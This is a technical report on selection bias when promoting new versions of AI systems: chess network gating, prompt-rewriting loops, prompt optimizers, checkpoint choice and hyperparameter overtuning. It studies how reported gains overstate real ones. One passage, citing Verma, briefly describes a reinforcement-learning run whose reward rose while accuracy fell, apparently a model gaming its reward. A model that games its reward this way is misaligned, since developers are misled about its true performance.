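Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, used to require new networks to win more than 55% of their games. Linscott (2018), in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, announced that the project would now promote almost every network, including those that measured up to 50 Elo points worse than the incumbent. (On the Elo rating scale, a 50-point deficit means scoring about 43%.) In the same discussion, a participant called jkiliani explained that the program would learn faster if it played with what it had just learned and would be less likely to get stuck, while the 50-point limit would still reject networks ruined by a bug.

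Some users objected when a network that measured 18 points worse was accepted. With few draws, a 500-game match has a standard error of about 16 points, so that network may well have been no weaker. In the Gaussian model of a single round, a threshold below zero is also correct when the average proposal is an improvement. Another participant, Michel Van den Bergh, similarly wrote that the best cutoff depends on the distribution of improvements and regressions, which nobody could know accurately and which would keep changing.

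A week later, Lyudmil Antonov argued that the new rule was slowing progress. The project's rating graph showed three long dips, and about 30 networks had passed without any overall gain. But the graph was unreliable. It showed network 92 as 130 points weaker than network 83, yet network 92 came out about 20 points ahead when the two played each other. Van den Bergh pointed out that the project used the same matches to choose networks and to measure progress, which biases the measurement, and that the matches kept repeating a few openings. Linscott soon lowered the floor to −150, because most matches used only one opening and weren't representative.

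Leela Zero, the Go project that Leela Chess Zero grew out of, kept its 55% gate. Participants in the discussion said this was partly because the gate predated DeepMind's publication of AlphaZero. The gate was also useful because Leela Zero saved networks at several points in each training cycle and could use the matches to weed out those that had trained too long and overfitted. The chess project produced only one network per cycle, and a gate is more useful when there are several candidates and some are likely to be bad.

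The program in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), built on a modified Leela Zero engine, also kept the rule that a new network must win 55% of 400 games to be promoted. Its developers trained the network to win by as many points as possible, so the matches were a separate check that it was still good at winning.

### Why a bad update did little lasting damage

In self-play, the average update should help because the network learns from a somewhat stronger player. The search looks further ahead than the network can on its own, so its moves are usually better than the network's first suggestions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes new games as slightly better than those already in the training data, which they gradually replace. The rules of the game also determine the winner, so the network can't raise its score by fooling a judge.

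The replay update has a comparable advantage. Its training data include the old tasks, so training works against the kind of harm a gate would test for. Plain fine-tuning lacks this protection, and so did the robot agent of Wei and colleagues, whose edits came from another agent's diagnosis of what had gone wrong.

Individual updates can still make a self-play program worse. In the main run by Tian and colleagues, which had no gate, the network's strength against fixed opponents went up and down throughout training. One rating method showed a clear decline between training steps 300,000 and 400,000. The network recovered, and by the end it won 60% of its games against an earlier model that had beaten top professionals 20–0.

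Such declines can be temporary because a bad network has limited influence on later ones. In that run, a new network appeared every 10 to 15 minutes, and the training data typically mixed games from more than 25 networks. If a network starts repeating a mistake, the search can find better moves and the training data will include games lost because of the mistake, so further training tends to correct it.

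A gate that compares each network only with its predecessor might have missed the decline anyway. Tian and colleagues calculated ratings from matches between successive networks, and those ratings kept rising through the same period. A network can learn to beat the previous version while getting worse against other opponents.

Developers can accept every update during training without making users rely on a temporarily weak network. Tian and colleagues accepted every update but chose the model they released by playing saved versions against each other. The winner came from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million. Similarly, the website for KataGo's public training run lists the latest network separately from the strongest one with a reliable rating. Volunteers play separate games to establish the ratings, and these make up about 2% of all games, so a careful choice at the end can take much less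 computation than a strict test at every step.

Both conditions are harder to meet outside games and simulations. Luo and colleagues note that when robots train on more data they have collected themselves, the gains are often modest, tend to level off and can reverse. A bad update can also cause damage, such as a worn gripper or a broken object, that neither later training nor restoring the previous software will repair.

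## Prompt-rewriting loops that keep whatever scores better

Under a keep-if-better rule, a round can end with the incumbent still in place, so promotion isn't forced. But noise can still get a harmful candidate promoted, and the scores that decide promotions still exaggerate progress. The most detailed evidence comes from Hu and Tang, who ran several hundred loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In loops with small selection sets, the reported gains were largely luck, and on some tasks entirely luck. But few of these loops ended up much worse than they started, and stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results.

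### The loop

The model starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, it is given the current instruction, a task description and four of its own mistakes, and it writes four new instructions. The loop scores each one on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stays the same for all 20 rounds, and applies keep-if-better. Separately, Hu and Tang score instructions on 600 held-out items.

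Most runs used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for), Banking77 (matching bank customers' messages to 77 intents) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems).

With 16 items, each item is worth 6.25 percentage points, and one extra correct answer is enough for a promotion.

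### Most rewrites after the first round do harm

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items. On TREC, 75 to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. On TREC, the proposal bias therefore changed from positive to negative once a rewrite had replaced the one-sentence instruction.

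Using a better model to write the instructions did not change this much. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote them for the smallest model, 9 to 20% of its later rewrites were improvements. This may be partly because the writing model is shown four mistakes but no information about what the current instruction gets right.

Forced promotion would do badly with proposals like these. For the smallest model on TREC, later rewrites lost 13.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Under the Gaussian model, promoting the best of four would still lose about 6 points, even with a perfect test.

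The loops could keep the current prompt instead of promoting a new one, and usually did. In the main study, the 32 keep-if-better runs with 16 selection items made only 69 promotions in 640 rounds. Of those, 19 lowered held-out accuracy, 13 of them by at least 1.8 points, which is about the standard error of the held-out measurement. With 256 items, there were 150 promotions, of which 49 lowered held-out accuracy, but only 17 by at least 1.8 points. Using more items mainly reduced the share of promotions that caused these larger drops and let the loops promote more of the real improvements. It did not reduce the overall share of promotions that lowered accuracy.

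### What the loops reported and what they gained

Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses and design of the main study before running it, and ran each combination of settings eight times. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool of 256 items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring, unlike the batch size in Wei and colleagues' robot experiment.

The table gives the results under keep-if-better. The gap is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

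| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

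On TREC, real gains grew with the size of the selection set, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, and no rule or set size gained more than 3.1 points. A more accurate test helps only if the proposals include worthwhile improvements. Testing on 256 items also takes sixteen times as many evaluations as testing on 16.

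Banking77 most clearly shows the difference between overstating progress and making a system worse. With 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, which is within the noise. Three earlier exploratory runs had shown an average loss of 5.4 points, but the larger study did not reproduce it. These results are strong evidence that keep-if-better overstates progress, but only weak evidence that it makes a system worse.

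A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved much more from the one-sentence start, by 37 to 39 points on TREC, but essentially all of that gain came from the first round. Hu and Tang then restarted it from a competent instruction from an earlier run, which is closer to the situation of a team with a mature product. With 16 items, the reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. On Banking77, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the held-out gain was 0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages cover eight runs each. Hu and Tang decided to add the last four runs after seeing the first four, which weakens the significance tests, but both batches showed effects in the same direction.

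### Lock-in

The Gaussian model assumes fresh test items in every round. These loops reuse their items, and so do most real systems. Reuse changes the comparison, because the incumbent's old luck stays in its score:

measured gain = true gain + candidate's luck − incumbent's luck.

As with the stored scores in the robot experiment, the incumbent's lucky score becomes an unplanned threshold that later candidates have to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 items, luck inflated the incumbent's score by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20, after subtracting the starting instruction's own luck. By then, a candidate with no luck of its own would have had to be almost 14 points better than the incumbent to match its score. With 256 items, the average inflation in rounds 11 to 20 was 1.7 points.

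The threshold is lower if candidates inherit some of the incumbent's luck. A rewrite that keeps a phrase that happens to suit those 16 items also keeps its benefit, so the threshold can't be calculated from the incumbent's inflation alone.

Two comparisons suggest that lock-in is real. With 16 items, first-round promotions, made before any luck had accumulated, overstated their gains by an average of 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 that the Gaussian model gives. Promotions over an incumbent that had won on the same items overstated theirs by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model gives for fresh items. Keep-if-better also promoted a candidate in only 11% of rounds in the actual loops, compared with 44% of decisions when Hu and Tang replayed them individually with a fresh draw of 16 items each time. The candidates in the replay came from other runs, so the percentages aren't strictly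 comparable.

It is much less clear whether lock-in does any harm. In the runs that scored every candidate on the held-out items, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on the held-out items fell only to 16%. Almost all of these late held-out improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, within one standard error of zero. Only 2.3% of late candidates improved by more than that, which is close to the 1.7% that beat the incumbent on the selection set. The data are consistent with either a steady loss of small improvements or no loss at all.

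Lock-in may even help by keeping out harmful rewrites. In one setting, with three runs, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set of 64 items every round. The loop made 33 promotions, 39% of them harmful, compared with 16 promotions, 25% of them harmful, when it reused the same items. The final gain on TREC was 14.4 points with new items and 21.3 with reused ones. The trial was small, though, and the runs with new items also happened to have fewer valid candidates per round.

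### Stricter rules did not do better over whole runs

Keep-if-better can let through harmful rewrites, so Hu and Tang tested three stricter gates. The McNemar test uses only the items on which the candidate and the incumbent differ, and promotes the candidate if its advantage on them is significant at the 5% level. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and promotes it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The pilot-calibrated gate is a version of the Bayes threshold that takes the average and spread of rewrite effects from an earlier pilot and also requires a positive measured gain.

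The table gives held-out gains in points with 16 selection items, and the number of promotions in all 640 rounds.

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K | Promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | +13.7 | +14.0 | −0.6 | +1.5 | 69 |
| McNemar test | +6.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Select-then-confirm | +15.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 | +1.1 | 31 |
| Pilot-calibrated gate | +12.4 | +11.5 | +0.5 | −4.3 | 50 |

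The McNemar test allowed no harmful promotions, but it allowed hardly any promotions at all. With 16 items, a candidate can pass only if it beats the current prompt on at least five items and loses on none, a lead of about 31 points. If it loses on any, it needs an even larger lead. The first rewrites on TREC gained only 5 to 7 points on average, so the test blocked most of the available improvement.

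The other two rules also failed to beat keep-if-better. Averaged over 32 matched pairs of runs, the pilot-calibrated gate finished 2.1 points behind, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the gate's interval suggests that any benefit is probably very small. The gate did worst on GSM8K, possibly because its pilot there was a single run and gave a poor estimate of the proposal bias.

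The same gate did help with isolated decisions. In the replay with fresh items, keep-if-better lost 0.47 points per decision on average, while the pilot-calibrated gate gained 0.28. The gate was no more accurate at picking good rewrites, since about 59% of its promotions did harm, against 58% for keep-if-better. It avoided losses mainly by promoting in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. In a loop that reuses its items, keep-if-better already promotes about as rarely as the gate did in the replay, which may be why adding the gate helped so little there.

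These results come from short runs on small selection sets, and most runs started from a poor instruction. They are weak evidence about mature systems, where a false promotion does more harm than a missed improvement. The whole-run study also did not include PACE, a sequential test designed for agents that edit themselves.

### Two widely used prompt optimizers

GEPA and MIPROv2 are prompt optimizers that many developers use through DSPy, a library for building programs out of language-model calls. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. At each step it takes one from the pool, runs it on a few training items, and has a language model read the transcripts and write a revision. If the revision does better on those items, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end it returns the prompt with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of candidate instructions,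 then searches among them, using earlier scores to decide which to try next. Both optimizers keep the starting prompt as a candidate, so a run can end without promoting a new one.

Hu and Tang ran both optimizers with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the prompts. The figures in the table are in percentage points, each averaged over five runs.

| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
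|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | +38.8 | +19.2 | +15.9 | +18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | +18.8 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | +6.2 | −0.9 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | +11.2 | +5.8 | +12.1 | +11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | +5.0 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but its actual gain was 19.2. The returned prompt scored 14.1 points too high on those items and the starting prompt scored 5.5 points too low, so not all of the excess is winner's curse.

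The size of the validation set made no clear difference to GEPA's real gains. All runs had the same budget of 1,000 scored answers, and testing each prompt on a smaller set used fewer of them. With 16 items, GEPA could revise its prompts about ten times as often as with 256, which made up for choosing badly among them. On TREC, the prompt it chose with 16 items was at least 4.9 points worse than the best one in its pool, compared with 0.2 points with 256. MIPROv2 has a fixed list of instructions, so it can't compensate by writing more, and its real gain on TREC doubled with the larger set.

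Longer searches made GEPA's reported gains less accurate. In runs with 2,250 scored answers and 16 validation items, the pool held 91 prompts, and the reported gain on TREC averaged 45.0 points, while the real gain averaged 18.5. When GEPA started from a strong prompt, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so none of this discredits them. The problem arises when a team expects the full improvement shown by the optimizer's validation score.

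### Other audits

Larger models show the same pattern. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that searches documents and writes cited reports with GPT-5.4. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, so about 40% of the gain carried over. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers copied from the training tasks, but these earned no extra reward even on the questions they came from, which counts against memorisation as the cause. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge, which would be expected to inflate the winner's score.

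They also found that the optimizer needed detailed feedback. When it received only an overall score, instead of separate comments on each aspect of the citations, its prompts did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

An optimizer that can keep the starting prompt sometimes does, and that can be the right choice. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. With Qwen3.8-27B as the target model, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged. SkillOpt, which edits a file of written advice and keeps an edit only if the selection score rises, accepted one of 20 edits on the same task. The selection score rose by 15.6 points, but the held-out score fell by 3.2.

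Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how large a gain luck alone would produce. They took the differences between the chosen version's scores and the original's, subtracted the average gain, flipped the signs at random and kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the optimizer had tried. Two results with another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, show why this is useful. On a set of maths problems, SkillOpt and GEPA each reported a gain of 6.0 points. SkillOpt had scored 20 versions on 50 problems, for which luck alone typically gives 6.2 points, and its held-out gain was 0.4. GEPA had scored three versions on 100 problems, for which luck would exceed 4.9 points only one time in twenty, and it kept 4.4 points on held-out problems. (The GEPA figures use a composite score that also rewards correct formatting.)

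The check has limits. With DeepSeek, the 95th percentile of gains from luck alone for SkillOpt on HotpotQA was about 9 points, so the 15.6-point gain that reversed with Qwen probably didn't come from selection luck alone. The edit may have suited those particular questions.

Scores fluctuate even when nothing has changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 maths problems, at a setting that should make its answers repeatable. On the second run, it solved six problems it had previously missed and missed nine it had previously solved. Most of the changes came from the way the server groups requests. They studied training a model's weights rather than rewriting prompts, but a prompt loop that compares two scores is subject to the same fluctuations.

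Some audits find a smaller overstatement. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the best prompt's score exceeded the paper's reference value by 1 to 3 points on average. Even that may overestimate the winner's curse. The reference value weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so part of the difference arises because the winner really is better than the others.

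A held-out gain also has to be weighed against the compute used to get it. The loops that Wang and colleagues ran on command-line tasks used five attempts per task, the same budget as attempting each task five times with the original harness. When the agent chose among those five attempts without seeing test results, it solved 72.3% of tasks, compared with 67.4% with the evolved harness. With test results to identify a successful attempt, the figures were 82.0% and 69.7%. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) compares harness evolution, prompt evolution and no evolution at equal budgets on simulated household tasks. The success rates were 65.7%, 64.2% and 64.2%, a statistical tie.

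Wang and colleagues did find one kind of task where rewriting the harness clearly helped. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play and 77.5 when it could also revise its harness. The games give frequent, detailed feedback, and there was a lot of room to improve. The harness also had to work only for the current game, so it didn't need to transfer to new tasks.

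Without a gate, results can depend heavily on early chance events. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and use them in later ones, without testing whether the notes help. One method raised success by 1.5 points in the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant, and the same method lowered success by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The agents sometimes recorded advice they could never follow, such as using a programming interface when they had only a browser.

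### A small audit set

A team can remove the bias from a loop's reported gain by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on items that the loop never uses for selection. With 64 such items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item loop uses on its candidates.

Hu and Tang tested the method on 151 runs with 16 selection items. The scores the loops reported were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The 64-item audit had no average bias and a typical error of 5.7 points. That error was 10.7 points with 16 audit items and 4.4 with 128.

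The loop's existing records are also enough to compute a correction. For each promotion, Hu and Tang shrank the winner's advantage over the other candidates in proportion to how much of it they estimated was luck. This removed nearly all of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points, and individual settings were still off by up to 8.5 points. The method compares candidates with one another, so it can't detect errors that all of them share, and these errors build up when a loop reuses its items.

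An audit is most useful when the selection set is small. For loops with 256 selection items, the self-report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for a 64-item audit. The audit also doesn't affect which instruction the loop keeps. If the team chooses between versions by their audit scores, the audit set becomes another selection set and its scores become biased too.

The audit's estimate is unbiased, but its typical error is about as large as the true gain of the 16-item loops, which averaged 6.2 points. An audit of that size can show that a reported 25-point gain is false, but not whether a particular run improved at all. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items at the noise levels in these tasks.

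## Picking a checkpoint or a hyperparameter setting

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and a team usually ships only one of them. Many teams also run a hyperparameter sweep, training the model with different settings and keeping the setting with the best validation score. Both choices have a natural incumbent. For checkpoints, it is the final one, which the team would have shipped without a comparison. For a sweep, it is the default setting or whichever setting the team already uses.

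A pipeline can drop the incumbent checkpoint or hyperparameter setting without anyone deciding to. A training script may save only the checkpoint with the best validation score and delete the rest, and a learning rate sweep may not include the current value. The top scorer then wins because the incumbent is not available as an option.

Even if the incumbent is included in the comparison, its single score competes with many others. If 500 settings were exactly as good as the default and all the errors were independent, the default would score highest about one time in 501. After a long search, promoting a candidate only if it beats the incumbent is therefore not much stricter than always promoting one.

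In short fine-tuning runs, choosing a checkpoint has brought little or no average gain over keeping the last one. Tuning hyperparameters helps more often, but a noticeable minority of searches end with a worse setting than they started with.

### Choosing a checkpoint or keeping the last one

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a team gains by choosing among a run's checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model on worked examples of a task. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on maths problems, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, giving 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. The checkpoints appeared to differ, with a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst measured accuracy across 75 runs.

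They compared three ways of choosing:

- **Accuracy** picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers on the validation questions.
- **Agreement** finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives it most often. This needs no answer key.
- **Loss** picks the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers, word by word.

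The maths runs used validation sets of 32 to 313 examples. Chang and colleagues then fixed their procedure in advance and trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, with up to 1,024 validation questions. Both times, they scored the chosen checkpoint and the final one on separate test questions. The table shows the chosen checkpoint's average gain over the final one, in percentage points.

| Rule | Maths, 32 examples | Maths, 305–313 examples | Commonsense, 32 questions | Commonsense, 1,024 questions |
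|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.31 | +0.01 | −0.78 | +0.09 |
| Agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| Loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.38 | −0.96 |

With 32 examples, every rule did worse on average than keeping the final checkpoint. More validation data clearly improved the accuracy and agreement rules, but only enough to match the final checkpoint. Chang and colleagues call these rules' gains over the final checkpoint unresolved because the 95% intervals all include zero. But the intervals are fairly narrow. For the accuracy rule in the full maths comparison, the interval runs from −0.33 to +0.35, so a large average benefit looks unlikely in these runs. A larger benefit is possible in a separate test on grade-school maths with 1,024 validation questions, where the gain was 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to +1.34.

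The final checkpoint was one of the candidates, so the accuracy rule was close to keep-if-better, except that it split ties evenly. The proposal bias was probably negative here, which would help explain why the rule did worse with small validation sets. On the full test set, the best-looking checkpoint beat the final one by only 0.97 points on average, although the gap between a run's best and worst was usually several times that. So the final checkpoint was near the top, and most of the others must have been below it or barely above it.

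The loss rule failed for a different reason. In the maths runs, going from 32 validation examples to more than 300 improved it by only 0.05 points, so noise can't have been the main problem. A model can get better at reaching the right answer while assigning less probability to the exact wording of the reference solution. When that happens, a larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of the loss, but the loss is still a poor guide to accuracy.

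A team that compares its selection method only with a weaker one can miss that doing nothing would have worked as well. With the full maths validation sets, the accuracy and agreement rules beat the loss rule by 0.7 to 0.9 points, but nearly all of that difference came from the loss rule doing worse than doing nothing.

Chang and colleagues also measured how much of an apparent gain is luck. They split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. That checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it and by 0.05 points on the other, even though each half had 250 to 2,000 questions. For the agreement rule, the gains were 0.28 and −0.03 points.

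### When the final checkpoint is a poor default

The final checkpoint was a strong incumbent in these experiments partly because the runs were short, with at most 756 training steps. Longer or less stable training can damage a model before the run ends, especially in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Shipping the last checkpoint of that run would have been a mistake, so comparing checkpoints can be worthwhile if the test is large enough to tell them apart.

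Verma's own test was too small at first. The project trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search for information and answer questions, and picked checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

Drops of 7 to 11 points are unsurprising on such a small test. A score on 36 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, and the TriviaQA drop amounts to only four questions. The scores were also peaks, so some winner's curse was to be expected.

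Luck may not explain the whole drop. Verma reports two 500-question evaluations of the same version of the agent, in which it scored 30.8% and 23.1% overall. Possible reasons include differences in how the evaluations extracted answers and described the search tool. That gap is as large as some of the drops, so a larger test doesn't help much if its setup keeps changing. The version that had looked best was still the best of its family in both evaluations.

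Verma recommends at least 500 questions for choosing a checkpoint, because the 95% margin of error on a single score near 50% falls from about 16 points with 36 questions to 4.4 with 500. Choosing between two checkpoints depends on the margin for the difference between their scores, which is about 6.2 points with 500 questions if their results are unrelated. If both answer the same questions and exactly one of them is right on 10% of those questions, the margin falls to about 2.8 points. Using the same questions for every checkpoint therefore makes the comparison much more sensitive without requiring more questions.

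### Averaging instead of choosing

If the differences between neighbouring checkpoints are mostly noise, a team can average their results instead of picking the best one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. Averaging results over several checkpoints made decisions more reliable, for example when using small models to predict a large model's performance.

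Averaging scores removes only the noise that changes from one checkpoint to the next. All the checkpoints answer the same test questions, so if the questions happen to suit the model, they inflate the average as well.

An averaged score also describes a stretch of training rather than a model the team can ship, so it is most useful for comparing two training recipes. The team can then ship the final checkpoint from the chosen recipe. If it commits to that rule in advance, it won't pick a checkpoint because of a lucky score.

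The agreement rule that Chang and colleagues tested also averages, because it pools the answers of all the checkpoints before choosing one. This may help explain why it overstated its gains by only 0.31 points, compared with 1.29 for the rule that picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

A more direct approach is to average the checkpoints' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ship the combined model. The team then doesn't need to pick a winner among the checkpoints. The combined model is a new candidate that could be worse than the final checkpoint, so it still needs a test against the incumbent, but one comparison leaves much less room for luck than a contest among 30 checkpoints.

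### Overtuning in hyperparameter sweeps

In a hyperparameter sweep, the true differences between candidates can be much larger, so there is more to gain or lose by choosing. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) uses the term "overtuning" for the loss of progress that a search had already made.

A search tries one setting after another, and at each point the setting with the best validation score so far is the leader. Suppose the first setting has a true error rate of 20%. A later leader has a true error rate of 15%, and the search then replaces it with one that scores better on validation data but has a true error rate of 16%. Overtuning is the final choice's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader so far, which is 1 point here. Relative overtuning divides that by the largest improvement any leader made over the first setting:

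relative overtuning = (16 − 15) / (20 − 15) = 0.2.

A value of 1 means the search has lost all its progress. If the value is above 1, the team would have done better to keep its starting setting.

Overtuning differs from overstatement because a validation score can be far too high without affecting which setting wins. It is also narrower than regret because it ignores good settings that the search tried but that never had the best validation score so far. A search can therefore have zero overtuning and still fail to select the best setting it tried.

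Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for seven published collections of tuning runs, which cover many datasets and learning algorithms. About 60% of the runs they could score showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. The starting setting stayed in the comparison throughout, so these failures happened under a keep-if-better rule.

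The 10% figure leaves out about 38.5% of all runs, those in which no leader improved on the starting setting by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula divides by that improvement, so it breaks down for these runs. Some of them probably also ended below their starting point, perhaps only slightly, so the share of all runs that ended worse than they began could be anywhere from about 6% to about 45%.

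Overtuning also varied a lot between collections. The FCNet collection had almost none. In two others, more than half of the scored runs showed overtuning, and more than 15% ended worse than they started.

### What makes overtuning more likely

Schneider and colleagues analysed one collection of 14,400 random searches in detail to find out what matters. Each search tried 500 settings, and the collection covered four learning algorithms, three measures of success, three dataset sizes and four ways of validating.

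Flexible models were the most prone to overtuning. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had about five times the odds of a simple linear model. Using 5,000 rows of data instead of 500 cut the odds by almost half. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

The validation method also affected overtuning. The simplest method trains on 80% of the data and validates on the other 20%. Five-fold cross-validation rotates the validation part so that every row is used for validation once, and repeating this five times with different splits gives 25 scores to average. Repeated cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by almost 40% compared with a single split, and made the remaining overtuning milder, but it takes 25 training runs per setting instead of one. Schneider and colleagues recommend it most strongly for small datasets, where a single validation set is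 noisiest and training usually takes the least compute.

Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide which setting to try next, was slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but when it did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. One of the two Bayesian methods also found settings that did better on new data.

But Bayesian optimization can make the reported score less trustworthy. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn ran it and random search on 64 datasets, repeating each search 100 times. To separate the effect of the search from that of picking a winner, they measured the average overstatement across all newly proposed settings, which doesn't depend on which setting wins. Under Bayesian optimization, this average rose during the search on 41 of 48 classification datasets, which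 means the search increasingly proposed settings that suited the particular validation set. Datasets that required predicting a number instead of a category were surprisingly resistant to this effect.

By the end of the search, the winning setting's validation accuracy was on average 3.3 points too high on datasets with two categories and 2.9 points too high on those with more. The validation sets had at most about 600 rows. On one large census dataset, ten-fold cross-validation reduced the error from 2.2 points to 1.3.

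### Other remedies for overtuning

Some remedies improve the choice of setting but make the reported score more overstated. One is to draw a new random split of the data for each setting instead of reusing the same one. In searches that used a single validation split and measured how well a classifier ranks cases by the area under the ROC curve, this raised the overstatement by about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale but reduced regret by 0.6 points. A likely explanation is that similar settings tend to suit the same validation set, so a fixed split can make a whole group of mediocre settings look good together, while with new splits luck varies independently from one setting to the next. Across all the conditions that Schneider and colleagues analysed, however, new splits slightly increased overtuning, so they aren't a general remedy.

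Another approach is to judge each setting partly by the results of similar ones. Bayesian optimization already builds a model that predicts scores across the range of settings, so the team can pick the setting with the best predicted score instead of the best observed one. This lowers an isolated high score more than one whose neighbours also did well, so unlike a uniform adjustment, it can change which setting wins. Schneider and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 118 datasets, by Lévesque, in which picking settings this way further improved results on new data.

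Lévesque also tried choosing the final setting on a separate set of data, but this worsened results because it left less data for the search. Stopping the search early helped only a little in the runs that Schneider and colleagues analysed, possibly because it can also prevent the search from finding better settings.

A team can also avoid picking a single winner. Auto-sklearn, a tool that automates the search, combines models trained with several of its best settings into an ensemble to make each prediction. Schröder and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles do better on new data than individual models. Ensembles take more computation to run, which may rule them out for large models.

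### Similar candidates count as fewer

A search has fewer independent chances for a lucky score than it has candidates, because similar candidates share much of their luck. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, and two prompts that differ by a few words usually get the same questions right.

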